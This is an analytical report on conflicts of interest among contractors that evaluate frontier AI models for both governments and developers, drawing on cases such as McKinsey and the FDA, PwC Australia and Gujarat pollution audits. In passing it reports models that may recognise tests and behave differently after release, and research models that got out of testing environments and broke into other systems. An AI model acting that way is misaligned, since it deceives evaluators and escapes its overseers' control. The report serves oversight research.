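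Accenture's similar partnership with OpenAI makes it less dependent on Anthropic, since it can sell OpenAI's models if demand for Claude falls. But it also gives Accenture a stake in how the two developers compare, and Faculty's staff will have access to Anthropic's internal systems. Both developers could reasonably ask what information passes between Faculty and Accenture's sales teams.

None of this is evidence that Faculty has softened a result or passed on a secret. The company had been Anthropic's embedded evaluator for less than three months by early December 2026.

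### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint is about who pays. Stanciuc's headline was that Anthropic was paying the firm that would evaluate it while admitting "this is not how it should work". She also noted that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code.

The second point may be more serious, because better funding would not fix it. Even if a government fund paid Faculty's fees, Accenture would still use Claude and sell services based on it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on the day of Anthropic's announcement, argued that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. The letter does not mention Accenture, but a partnership that trains 30,000 people to use and sell Claude seems unlikely to meet that condition.

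Evelyn Aswad, a professor of international law at the University of Oklahoma, published *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* on the website Just Security on 22 October (Aswad, 2026). Aswad asked whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight. Accenture's conflicts of interest are only part of that question, because even an evaluator with no commercial ties would provide little oversight if the developer could decide what it saw or prevent it from publishing.

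Anthropic has answered some of these concerns by presenting Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, arguing that a company that helps businesses and governments use AI knows how people use it in practice. This is a fair argument for some kinds of test, because an evaluator that has watched thousands of employees use Claude may notice risks that a laboratory would miss. It is less persuasive for weapons tests, where experience with office software helps little.

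Anthropic also said that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that it remained responsible for the safety of its models. This answers the worry that the company might use Accenture's approval to avoid responsibility, but that approval might still be too easy to get.

Anthropic's most substantial answer was to bring in other evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, that SecureBio was also working as an evaluator, and that Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR sent six people, who can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Readers will be able to tell whether Faculty's report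 on a risk is noticeably milder than METR's only if both evaluators examine that risk and publish their conclusions.

In the same update, Anthropic said an independent evaluator should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough not to depend on Anthropic financially. Its operational independence is more doubtful because it has given Claude Code to tens of thousands of its developers, though it could switch to a competitor's tool.

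In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation agreement, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, described the commercial partnership as a way for clients to "embed AI everywhere responsibly and at speed". Faculty's reports could help or harm that business.

### What Faculty could have disclosed in 2024

If AISI had asked Faculty in the autumn of 2024 for a complete list of its clients, owners and other ties to AI developers, an honest answer would have included any work for Anthropic already under way, perhaps the computational biology tasks. If that work began later in the winter, a duty to report new clients during the contract would have covered it.

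The list could not have included Accenture's use of Claude Code or its sale of Claude-based services, because Accenture did not yet own Faculty and had not signed the partnership that made it a large customer and seller of Anthropic's products. Even if Accenture was already training engineers on Anthropic's models, Faculty would have had no reason to mention another company's business. The embedded evaluation agreement was also two years away, so any work Faculty was doing for Anthropic at the time was a much smaller job.

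A duty to update the disclosure would not have helped much either if it ended with the contract. Faculty's last known contract with AISI ended on 31 March 2025, a little over eight months before Accenture's new partnership with Anthropic and about nine months before Accenture announced that it was buying Faculty. Faculty may no longer have had a government contract under which to report the most serious conflicts by the time they appeared.

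## How could work for a developer distort a government's tests?

A contractor can make a dangerous model look safer without falsifying anything, for example by skipping an awkward question or giving up on a difficult attack a day early. It might do this because of fees, access to models, hopes of a job, or habits its staff picked up while working for a developer. Leaks can also spoil a government's test, even if the contractor is impartial.

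### Why a contractor might go easy on a developer

An evaluator that depends on developers for steady work has reason to keep them happy. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) warns that this dependence could lead the evaluator to produce favourable assessments. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict of interest where an evaluator sells other services to the developers it tests.

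Irregular was probably in this position in early 2025, when its work for AISI and OpenAI seems to have overlapped. If it had reported a serious weakness to AISI, it could have embarrassed a company that was giving it work. Nothing suggests that Irregular held back. The pressure on a contractor to hold back also depends heavily on whether the developer knows who reported the weakness. A government can pass on a finding without naming the contractor, though in such a small field the developer could often guess.

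Developers can also withhold access. METR is funded by donations, but it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also gave it access to models and free use of them. METR also lists a partnership with AISI, so it is a shared contractor on a broad definition. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) draw on the idea of "structural capture" to describe such dependence, in which researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose access, even if nobody censors them.

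Sometimes the developer's control is visible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable worry. But a government that had only the public version would have to take much of the argument on trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time.

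Some evaluators have less to lose from a break with developers. A member of Redwood Research who posts as Buck on the forum LessWrong wrote that such a break would be a disappointment for Redwood but "by no means an existential threat".

Even if a firm has no reason to please a developer, some of its employees may. A tester who hopes to join a frontier developer might not want to be known there as the person who delayed a launch. The nearest public example is METR's disclosure, quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. This is evidence of closeness, but nobody has shown that it changed a finding. Career hopes can also make a tester stricter, since finding a flaw that the developer's own staff missed is a good way to impress the developer.

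Testing habits are harder to notice because they involve no wish to favour anyone. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, which fits a developer's schedule. But according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. A contractor that carried this habit into government work would miss the same kind of problem.

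Hiring a second contractor might not help. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and ideas about which risks matter. The researchers fear a "monoculture" in which evaluators scrutinise one another's work too little.

### Where judgment enters a result

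The choice of tasks can shape a test's result. A biology test could focus on textbook facts, or it could ask the model to troubleshoot a failed experiment, which is probably closer to the help a novice would need. A contractor could defend either choice, and the two tests might give very different results for the same model.

The tester's effort matters just as much. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a certain hacking task on each independent attempt. A tester who tries once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, while a tester who tries ten times has only about an 11% chance of seeing it fail every time. Both could truthfully write that they had tested the model on the task.

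Small differences in grading can also decide a result. In Deloitte's uplift trial for Anthropic, the aided group scored about 2.5 times as high as the unaided group, below the limit of 2.8 times. If the graders had given the unaided group 22.5% instead of 25%, the result would have reached the limit. One grader reading the marking guide more strictly than another could easily produce that difference of 2.5 percentage points.

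People can agree about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that was partly about AI taking over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR, which had read the private version of the report, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

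The public report also stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that the company might plausibly exceed a factor of 2 overall, and that METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Both "less than two" and "roughly two" describe 1.97 accurately, but readers would interpret them differently. Anthropic was describing itself, but a contractor that drafts findings for a government has to make the same kind of choice of wording about a model whose developer may also be its client.

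### Why a weak test can look like a safe model

A test shows that a model can do at least what it did during the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such results as lower bounds that protection has to go beyond, though nobody can be certain how far. To rule out misuse, evaluators would have to be better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous abilities.

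A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester didn't try hard enough to find it. The model may also have recognised the test and changed its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a deceptive model that can recognise a test might appear harmless during it and act differently after release.

Readers of the report can rarely tell these explanations apart, because the test questions usually have to stay secret. Buck distinguishes between assessors who hide a company's secrets and assessors who hide their own, and puts METR and AISI in the second group for their dangerous-capability tests. This secrecy protects the test but also prevents outsiders from judging its quality.

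A contractor that quietly made less effort would not stand out, because honest testers often produce weak results too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that testers would miss fewer dangerous abilities if they had more time and deeper access. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS, lists Apollo Research, METR and the American institute among evaluators that lack the time and access to test rigorously.

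A contractor's mistakes are easier to catch when they overstate a model's danger than when they understate it. If a contractor wrongly reports that a model is dangerous, the developer has a strong reason to dispute the result and can run its own tests. The developer has little reason to dispute a mistaken report that the model is safe, and the government has no obvious reason to pay for a second opinion.

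### When would shading a finding pay?

To shade a finding is to make it milder than the evidence supports. A simple model compares what a contractor could lose by being honest with what it could lose by being caught. Shading pays when

pV > qR

where

- V is the value of the future business the contractor expects from the developer;
- p is the added chance of losing that business after an adverse finding;
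- q is the chance that someone catches the contractor shading;
- R is what the contractor would lose if caught, including government work and other clients.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is £4 million, p is 0.3 and R is £10 million. An honest adverse finding then costs the contractor £1.2 million on average, and shading breaks even when q is £1.2 million divided by £10 million, or 12%. A contractor that cared only about money would shade the finding if it thought the chance of discovery was below 12%.

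The result is very sensitive to V. If the developer's business were worth £40 million, pV would be £12 million, which is more than R. Shading would then be profitable even if discovery were certain, so better detection alone could not prevent it. Hiding the contractor's name from the developer would lower p instead. In the original example, cutting p to 0.1 would lower the break-even chance of discovery to 4%.

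Nobody has measured q for AI testing. It may well be below 12%, given how closely a shaded test resembles a hurried one.

In the model, a contractor is a single calculating person. In a real firm, a manager might earn a bonus for keeping the developer's business and leave before anyone discovers the shading, so other people would bear R. Many testers would also refuse to mislead a government, however much they were paid. For a nonprofit such as METR, V would have to stand for access, which is hard to value in pounds.

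The most serious omission is unconscious bias. A tester who sincerely believes that a friendly developer's model is safe never compares pV with qR, so a larger penalty would not change their behaviour. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, even without conscious intent. They want evaluators to expect this bias and manage it, as forensic scientists have had to do. Someone checking the tester's work could still find the error, but only if they do not share the tester's assumptions.

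### Leaks in both directions

Developers want high scores on most tests but usually want low ones on tests for dangerous capabilities, so a developer could use leaked questions to lower its model's score. For example, a model might be able to answer half the questions on a 600-question chemistry test. If 60 typical questions leaked and the developer trained the model to refuse them all, its score would fall from 50% to 45%, even though it would know as much chemistry as before.

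A leak like this could happen by accident. A specialist who writes questions for a government and later for a developer will probably draw on the same ideas both times. The developer might then strengthen its safeguards in exactly the areas the government planned to test, without knowing it. Running a test can also expose its questions, because a model on the developer's servers receives every one and the developer may keep a record. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, partly to protect test questions they have held back.

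Developers could learn something about a secret test from its scores alone. In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, developers start with a rough idea of what each test rewards and refine it whenever a score surprises them. Switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The simulation is meant to suggest hypotheses and concerns ordinary tests, where developers want high scores. Still, a contractor that helped a developer interpret its results on a government test could speed up the same kind of learning.

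Developers could also lose secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who review several AI companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one to another. This is knowledge that people pick up from experience and may not realise they are passing on, such as a sense of which safeguards tend to fail.

Most documented leaks have been cruder. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the defence think tank RUSI that Google supported, describes two. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and a complete copy appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In the other case, a company working for Anthropic left a folder open to the public. It contained guidance on which websites to use in training Anthropic's models, and there was no evidence that anyone misused it.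 Neither leak involved a government test, but both followed from giving outsiders sensitive material.

Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored groups among the main threats to developers' models. A shared contractor is an attractive target for such groups because it may hold both a government's test questions and several developers' secrets, so one break-in could expose both. The contractor could also reveal one developer's secrets to its government client, either deliberately or by letting them slip in conversation.

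Under a policy published in February, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake, but they failed. METR (2026) believes that the attackers saw no sensitive information, and it called both incidents near-misses.

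Fear of leaks can weaken a government's tests even if nothing leaks. Hurel and colleagues found that developers restrict an evaluator's access when they distrust its security, and the evaluator then lacks the information it needs for a good assessment.

### The case for contractors with both kinds of client

A contractor with income from governments or donations can better afford to lose a developer as a client. In August 2026 METR announced donation commitments of around $71 million over six months, which must make it easier for METR to risk offending a company. But government work may not bring in enough money to give every contractor this independence, and Irregular's contracts with AISI probably did not.

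Contractors also sell a reputation for rigour. A developer that wants to convince the public needs an evaluator that people believe, and an evaluator that never criticises anyone becomes less useful to that developer. In the model, this makes R larger and p smaller.

METR's dealings with Anthropic offer some evidence that developers do not always punish public criticism by cutting an evaluator off. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Its objections included the small sample and framing of a staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access and mentioned the earlier reviews in its announcement. But Anthropic had promised to bring in outside evaluators and would have found it awkward to exclude the best-known one. METR's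 criticism also concerned the quality of an argument, which is an easier test of a developer's tolerance than a finding that forced Anthropic to delay a profitable model.

Work inside developers probably also makes evaluators more skilled. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many of these depend on procedures such as how the company monitors its models and responds to worrying behaviour. An evaluator who has seen those procedures will know better what to ask on a government's behalf. Apollo Research has an interest in making this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument does not depend on its motives and is consistent with other evaluators' complaints about short deadlines and limited access.

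A government can get some of this expertise without handing over the whole test. Thurnherr and colleagues describe joint development, in which an AI institute builds a test with outside specialists. The institute can oversee the work more easily and add classified information, but this takes more staff time and coordination. Its staff would then know which questions the contractor had wanted to leave out.

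How much a government gains from sharing contractors with developers depends on the test. Experience inside a developer should help most with drawing out a model's abilities and testing its safeguards, because those tasks depend on knowledge of how models fail, which is hard to get elsewhere. It should help least with tasks like grading a plan for a chemical weapon, because the grader needs to be a chemist. A government loses little by giving that job to a chemist with no ties to developers, if it can find one.

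### Has a shared contractor changed a government's finding?

There is no well-known case in which a shared contractor changed a government's finding to suit a developer. The worry comes from the contractor's incentives and from how much judgment testing requires.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Contract notices seldom connect a contractor to a particular test, and governments keep many results secret, so outsiders usually have nothing to compare. Developers' own problems are similarly hard to see from outside. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their testing environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Outsiders could not have discovered these incidents before the companies reported them, and could not verify the reports afterwards.

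A distorted test would be harder still to discover, since the contractor might not know about it either. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that the public would learn of one in every twenty distorted tests. If one test had been distorted, the public would have a 95% chance of hearing nothing about it.

The absence of reported cases is somewhat better evidence against blatant fraud, because faking a result would usually involve several people, any of whom might talk, and would leave records. It is very weak evidence that no tester stopped a day early. To detect that, a government would need two teams, one with ties to the developer and one without, to test the same models repeatedly. One comparison would prove little, because two honest teams can also disagree, but if the team with ties kept finding less, that would be hard to explain as ordinary disagreement.

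## What have other industries learned from evaluators with two clients?

Consulting, accounting and pollution control offer better evidence than AI testing does, because investigators have read contractors' internal emails and economists have repeated auditors' measurements. The evidence concerns three problems, each of which can occur without the others. An evaluator may soften its findings to please a paying client, pass one client's secrets to another, or hide from one client that it also works for another, which prevents the first client from taking precautions.

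### McKinsey and the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies can sell and monitors their safety afterwards. The consulting firm McKinsey advised the agency for more than a decade. For much of that time, McKinsey also advised Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, on how to sell its drugs and deal with the FDA.

The most detailed account is the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote largely from McKinsey's documents. The FDA gave McKinsey 76 contracts between 2008 and 2022 and paid it more than $140 million. Purdue and its affiliates hired McKinsey at least 75 times between 2004 and 2019. McKinsey told the committee who had worked on 37 of the FDA contracts, and each of those teams included someone who also worked for Purdue at some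 point. At least 22 consultants worked for both the FDA and an opioid maker.

Some of this work overlapped in subject as well as in time. In 2011 McKinsey had a $1.8 million contract to help set the goals of the FDA office that watches for harm from drugs already on sale. Four of the nine consultants were working for Purdue at the same time. Two members of the team were preparing Purdue for a meeting with the FDA about the safety of OxyContin for children, and had promised it scripts and rehearsals. Another had worked on a 2009 project in which McKinsey advised Purdue to join other opioid makers and "defend against strict treatment by the FDA" over a safety programme. The office McKinsey was now advising helped to oversee that programme.

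In December 2017, a McKinsey partner began work on a $2.7 million contract to help reorganise the FDA office that reviews new drugs. Two days earlier, the same partner had started a project on Purdue's future that included assessing drugs Purdue expected to submit to that office.

McKinsey also worked for the FDA through an intermediary, and some of AISI's testers may have a similar arrangement. In 2016, the nonprofit MITRE hired McKinsey as a subcontractor, for about $1.2 million, to look for gaps in the clinical evidence that regulators use. Four of the six McKinsey consultants on that job were working or had previously worked on Purdue projects.

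The committee found that McKinsey staff shared information about the FDA with colleagues who worked for Purdue. In May 2016 a partner suggested that colleagues tell Purdue about their work on Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drug safety, because it would be "v useful for them in opioids". A draft presentation for Purdue then included details of how the FDA organised Sentinel. Later drafts left those slides out, and the committee could not tell whether Purdue saw them. In January 2018 a senior FDA official sent McKinsey a list of spending proposals, apparently about opioids, and asked the recipient to share it with no more than three named colleagues. One of those colleagues forwarded it to a consultant who worked for Purdue. The documents do not show that the FDA information reached Purdue itself.

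It is harder to tell whether McKinsey's advice to the government was biased. The best evidence is a memo that McKinsey sent to the incoming health secretary, Alex Azar, in early 2018. While colleagues were drafting it, a partner who served Purdue proposed that the government pay only for opioids in forms that are harder to abuse. Such a rule would have hurt the cheaper generic drugs that competed with OxyContin. The partner also wanted the memo to mention the "important societal benefit" of opioids. One colleague had already warned that people who served opioid makers should not influence that section, and another objected to several of the suggestions. The drafter still adopted some of them. The committee thought parts of the final memo appeared to suit McKinsey's opioid clients, but it did not show that the memo changed a government decision.

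In another case, a McKinsey consultant apparently exaggerated what Sentinel could reveal about whether opioids work, and the claim got into a speech by the head of the FDA. A colleague complained that the consultant "made it up entirely". The consultant had worked for both an opioid maker and the FDA, but consultants with only one client also exaggerate.

The evidence on disclosure is much clearer. One agreement, covering ten of the 37 projects, required McKinsey to report immediately any fact that might make a reasonable person doubt its impartiality. The FDA could find no such report, and said it had learned about McKinsey's opioid clients from the news in early 2021. McKinsey replied that its proposals had often mentioned its experience in the drug industry. One proposal from 2019 said that a partner had worked on abuse-deterrent opioids, but it did not name Purdue or say that the partner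 had worked for Purdue and the FDA at the same time. The FDA must have known that McKinsey had clients in the industry, but it did not know which consultants were working for which company, or on what, and it needed those details to judge the risk.

McKinsey's best defence, made in its *Statement on report by the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022), is that its FDA work dealt with administration and operations and that it never advised the agency on regulatory decisions or specific products. This makes it less likely that the overlap affected any single approval. But under one of the Sentinel contracts, McKinsey was to help decide which uses of the system should come first, and those priorities affect which dangers an agency notices. An evaluation contractor that writes a threat model for an AI institute has similar influence.

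McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to resolve the case, mostly over its advice on selling OxyContin and a former partner's destruction of documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey* (2024). The settlement also covered an allegation that McKinsey knowingly misled the FDA between 2014 and 2017. According to Boynton, in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Brian Boynton Delivers Remarks*, McKinsey told the FDA while seeking the first Sentinel contract that it had a policy of keeping consultants off competitively sensitive projects for a significant period after they had worked for the agency. It then assigned consultants to the FDA and to Purdue around the same time.

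McKinsey admitted that it had not told the FDA about this. No court ruled on whether it had intended to mislead the agency. McKinsey (2024) later called its work for opioid makers "a source of profound regret". The FDA had already moved to cut ties with the firm after the House committee's findings, according to the trade publication MM+M.

The FDA was also a larger client than Purdue. Purdue paid McKinsey about $93 million from 2004 to 2019, or around $6 million a year, while the FDA paid it roughly $10 million a year from 2008. McKinsey had other opioid and drug company clients, so these figures understate what it stood to lose by upsetting the industry. Even so, they suggest that a government cannot assume that paying a contractor more than any single company does will secure its loyalty.

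### PwC Australia and the secret tax plans

PwC Australia, part of the accounting and consulting group PwC, misused a government's secrets to win business. Peter Collins, its head of international tax, took part in confidential consultations with the Australian Treasury about laws to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. He signed a confidentiality agreement in December 2013, then told colleagues in Australia and abroad what the Treasury was planning. PwC staff used the information to offer existing and potential clients ways around the main new law, which took effect on 1 January 2016. According to the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023), this put A$180 million of tax a year at risk. PwC earned at least A$2.5 million from the first round of the work.

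The Australian Taxation Office noticed the effects of the leak before it found the cause. By April 2016 it knew that companies were working to avoid the new law, and towards the end of the year it demanded documents from the four largest accounting firms. PwC claimed that thousands of its documents were protected by legal privilege, which keeps certain legal advice confidential. The tax office eventually obtained some internal emails, and at the end of 2017 it found hints in them that Collins had broken confidence. In a 2022 court case about some 15,500 PwC documents, a judge ruled that the firm had wrongly claimed privilege for more than half of them.

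Secrecy rules prevented the tax office from telling the Treasury what it suspected. In February 2018, a few months after the tax office found those hints, Collins signed another confidentiality agreement with the Treasury. The tax office showed selected documents to the federal police, but about a year later the two agencies concluded that they did not have enough evidence for a formal investigation. In July 2020 the tax office referred the matter to the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax agents. The public learned about it in January 2023, seven years after the law took effect.

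The board ended Collins's registration as a tax agent and barred Collins from reapplying for two years. It also found that PwC had not managed its conflicts of interest properly. In May 2023 a Senate committee published 144 pages of redacted PwC emails, which showed that several partners had known about the plan. The chief executive stood down that month. In July PwC let eight partners go, including the chief executive, according to InDaily Queensland's *The world ‘deserves the truth’ behind PwC scandal* (2024).

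PwC first promised to separate its government work from the rest of the firm and give it its own board. In November 2023 it instead sold its government consulting business to an investment company, which renamed it Scyne Advisory. PwC agreed not to compete for most government work for five years. The Australian Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025) reports that the firm also agreed not to bid for any new federal work from April 2024, a pause that lasted until July 2025.

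When the scandal broke, PwC had 188 federal contracts worth an estimated A$506.7 million. By June 2025 it had three, worth about A$11.6 million. The department then decided that agencies could consider PwC like any other supplier, subject to extra monitoring until mid-2027. Police and regulators were still investigating former partners.

The leak looks irrational given the size of that loss, since the contracts were worth about 200 times the known fees from the scheme. If a firm cared only about money and expected discovery to end all of those contracts, it would have gone ahead only if it thought the chance of discovery was below about 0.5%. This calculation is rough, because a contract's value is much more than the profit on it and PwC probably hoped to earn more than the first round of fees.

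But PwC's tax partners could gain from the scheme while colleagues in other parts of the firm stood to lose the government contracts. An independent review commissioned by PwC found that the firm's emphasis on individual success encouraged partners to think about their own financial performance before the firm's health. An AI institute that relies on a large firm's fear of losing government work should therefore find out whether the people doing the testing would bear any of the loss.

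The leak also "did not occur as part of a procurement process", according to the department, so a rule requiring bidders to disclose their other clients would not have covered it. AI institutes run a similar risk if they ask outside specialists for informal advice on what to test.

Information can also leak between private clients. According to Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026), another large accounting firm, KPMG Australia, confirmed in June 2026 that its staff had shared sensitive information about the telecoms company Optus with colleagues who were bidding to audit Optus's rival, Telstra. A developer might fear that an evaluator that tests several companies' models would similarly use its secrets to try to win work from a competitor.

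### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The McKinsey and PwC cases cannot show how often paid evaluators slant their findings, because investigators looked at those firms only after something had gone wrong. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, gives much better evidence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants got their environmental audits (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

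Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Because the plant chose and paid the auditor, it could hire a different one if it disliked the results.

The system had several safeguards on paper. Auditors needed certification and could lose it for inaccurate reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. In practice, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably making up the numbers.

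The experiment included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system, and the others kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit.
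- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Near the end of the second year, the agency also repeated readings at a random sample of the plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors had reported with readings someone else took at the same place soon afterwards.

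Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which would leave roughly 6%.

The researchers looked at auditors who worked under both systems at once. These auditors reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest people. They evidently knew how to measure pollution accurately and did so when their incentives changed.

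The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with the new system than at plants in the other group, a modest change relative to how much plants differed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

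The experiment cannot show which of the four parts made the difference, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Random assignment meant that an auditor could not lose a client by reporting high pollution. Repeat checks made it more likely that someone would catch a false reading, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if they were caught. Any of these could explain much of the improvement. To separate their effects, the experiment would have needed other groups of plants, such as one that got the repeat checks but still chose and paid its own auditors.

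Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped in its own right, but the researchers did not randomise that part separately. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit. Better pay might therefore have done little in Gujarat without the repeat checks. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the package could not be sure of getting the same result.

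Gujarat's old system resembles Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture more than it resembles a contract with AISI. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly, as the plants did with their auditors. When AISI hires Deloitte, the government chooses the contractor and pays the fee, so the developer cannot replace Deloitte. The concern there is Deloitte's other work for the developer. The Gujarat auditors' incentives did not depend on selling the plants anything else, so the experiment does not show how much such side business would distort a test.

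### Drug studies and credit ratings

Medical research offers more evidence about payment, though none of it comes from an experiment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would do so.

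The sponsored studies did not seem worse on most of the usual measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. The difference probably came partly from choices these measures do not capture, such as which rival treatment to test against. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less well. Evaluators of AI models make similar choices when they select tasks and write up scores, and a checklist of good testing practice could miss those choices too.

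The review does not prove that sponsorship caused all of the difference. Companies may mostly fund studies of drugs they already expect to succeed, in which case even honest researchers would report more favourable results. Drug sponsors are also testing products they want to sell, and often have some control over the study, whereas an AI institute's contractor is working for the institute on that job. Its developer clients could well have a smaller effect on the results.

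Credit ratings come closer to the problem of future business. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and it can choose a different agency for its next bonds. Duflo and colleagues report that Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

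Strobl and Xia's results go beyond one agency being more generous overall, which a difference in method could explain. The pattern they found is what one would expect if the hope of future fees affected ratings, but companies that promise more business may also differ in other ways that are hard to rate. A gap between two ratings also does not show which one is closer to the truth.

Griffin and Tang (2011) avoided the problem of comparing different agencies by studying one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments backed by bundles of loans. A business-oriented team issued the ratings, and an internal team monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the difference between the teams predicted which ratings the agency would later downgrade. The monitoring team may have had better information because it made its judgments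 later, but the study still suggests that an evaluator can publish a less accurate result than it has the expertise to produce.

Other industries have been slow to act on this kind of evidence. After a series of American accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee auditors and limited the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. When Duflo and her colleagues published their experiment, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

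### Does the comparison with AI hold?

The Gujarat experiment worked because a second team could repeat the measurement. Two competent people with the right instruments should get similar pollution readings from the same chimney. Testers have no agreed way to measure how much an AI model would help someone build a weapon, so a gap between two teams' scores would not show that either had been lenient.

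AI models are, however, easier to check than pollution in one respect. A plant's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and let a second team test it a month later. A second expert could also re-mark a sample of the answers without knowing the first expert's marks. This would have caught an overly generous grader in Deloitte's uplift trial, but not a contractor that left out a difficult task, because there would have been no answer to mark.

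Gujarat also had enough pollution readings to reveal a suspiciously large cluster just below the legal limit. AI institutes have very few comparable results, and a single figure just under a limit, like the one from Deloitte's trial, cannot show whether anyone marked too leniently.

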